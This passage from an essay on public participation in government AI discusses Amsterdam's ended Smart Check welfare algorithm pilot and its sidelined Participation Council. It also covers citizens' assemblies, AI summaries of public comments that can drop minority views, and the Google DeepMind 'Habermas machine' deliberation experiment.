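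Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The review in Amsterdam could end in rejection because the city had decided beforehand what the tool had to achieve, it measured the results on real cases, and an elected politician who would have to defend the tool in public had the power to stop it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal probably helped, because it had shown how much such a tool could harm a government.

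But the test could only show whether the model worked. The Participation Council had asked whether the city should score its residents at all, and the city never put that question to a vote. City council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. If the pilot had gone well, the Participation Council's objection would probably have changed nothing.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including Smart Check and a Chinese policing platform, to identify features that enable authoritarian practices. One is "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures that nobody really enforces. The term fits Smart Check's consultation better than it fits the bias tests, which helped end the project.

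Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. A critic of the decision could fairly say that the city held the algorithm to a standard its staff had never met.

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. There is no evidence of a link to Smart Check. The city's executive appoints the six to twelve members of the replacement, which was set up under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but can still reject it. Former members of the old council can't join.

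A right to appeal a decision may not make up for having little say before it is made. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions.

### Citizens' assemblies and AI summaries

Members of the Participation Council had direct experience of welfare, but a government can also consult a cross-section of the public. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents hear from experts, discuss a question over several meetings and make recommendations. They can supply judgements that no reviewer can. In the heatwave case, they could discuss whether the government should pay £6 million or £9 million to save a life, and give their reasons.

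Assemblies are slow and usually small. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI can gather views from far more people. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. California's Engaged California programme, which combines online discussion with AI summaries, first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

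Weinberg warns that such summaries tend to lose unusual views and make people sound more united than they are. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transport plan, and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may mention their concern only as "community impact", and neither the organisers nor the participants can easily tell that the specific concern is missing.

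Staff could detect this loss by reading a random sample of the comments. If they read 300 of the 10,000, they should find about six from the group of 200, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 400. At two minutes a comment, this takes ten hours. The sample is less reliable for rarer views: if only ten people had raised the concern, it would miss all of them about three times in four.

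The best-known experiment in this field tested the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from a free exchange of reasons among equals. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statements with the highest predicted support and criticised the winner, which the machine then revised.

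More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to both the majority's view and the minority's criticisms. The main results held in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

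A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained facilitators. Critics have also objected that the members wrote to a machine and never argued with one another, which is far from what Habermas had in mind. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. A carefully worded compromise may also hide a disagreement that a minister needs to know about, such as one over who should lose a benefit.

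The Habermas machine's output is easier to check than an ordinary AI summary, because each member knows what they think and can tell in a minute whether the statement reflects it. Checking the statement therefore takes far less effort than writing it. A programme with 15,000 responses could gain the same advantage by showing people how the software classified their answers and letting them correct the classification. Weinberg recommends this, and would bar any tool that preserves minority views less well than human summarisers do.

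What happens after the summary determines whether such methods restore the lost layer of analysts and advisers. An assembly restores part of it if its members approve the text, meet the minister and can answer questions. If the minister asks them what should happen to tenants in month thirteen, they may give an answer that nobody had written down or ask for better figures. If the minister receives only a page of AI-written themes, the government has again automated the analysts' work, with the public's opinions as the data.

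Even a good assembly isn't enough by itself. Its members can say what a life is worth to them, but they can't easily tell whether the estimate of 40 lives is right, and they depend on officials for the list of options. Assemblies also take time. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel of residents that has worked alongside the city's engineers throughout an image-recognition project, and notes that panels require a substantial commitment from everyone involved. The same page credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop.
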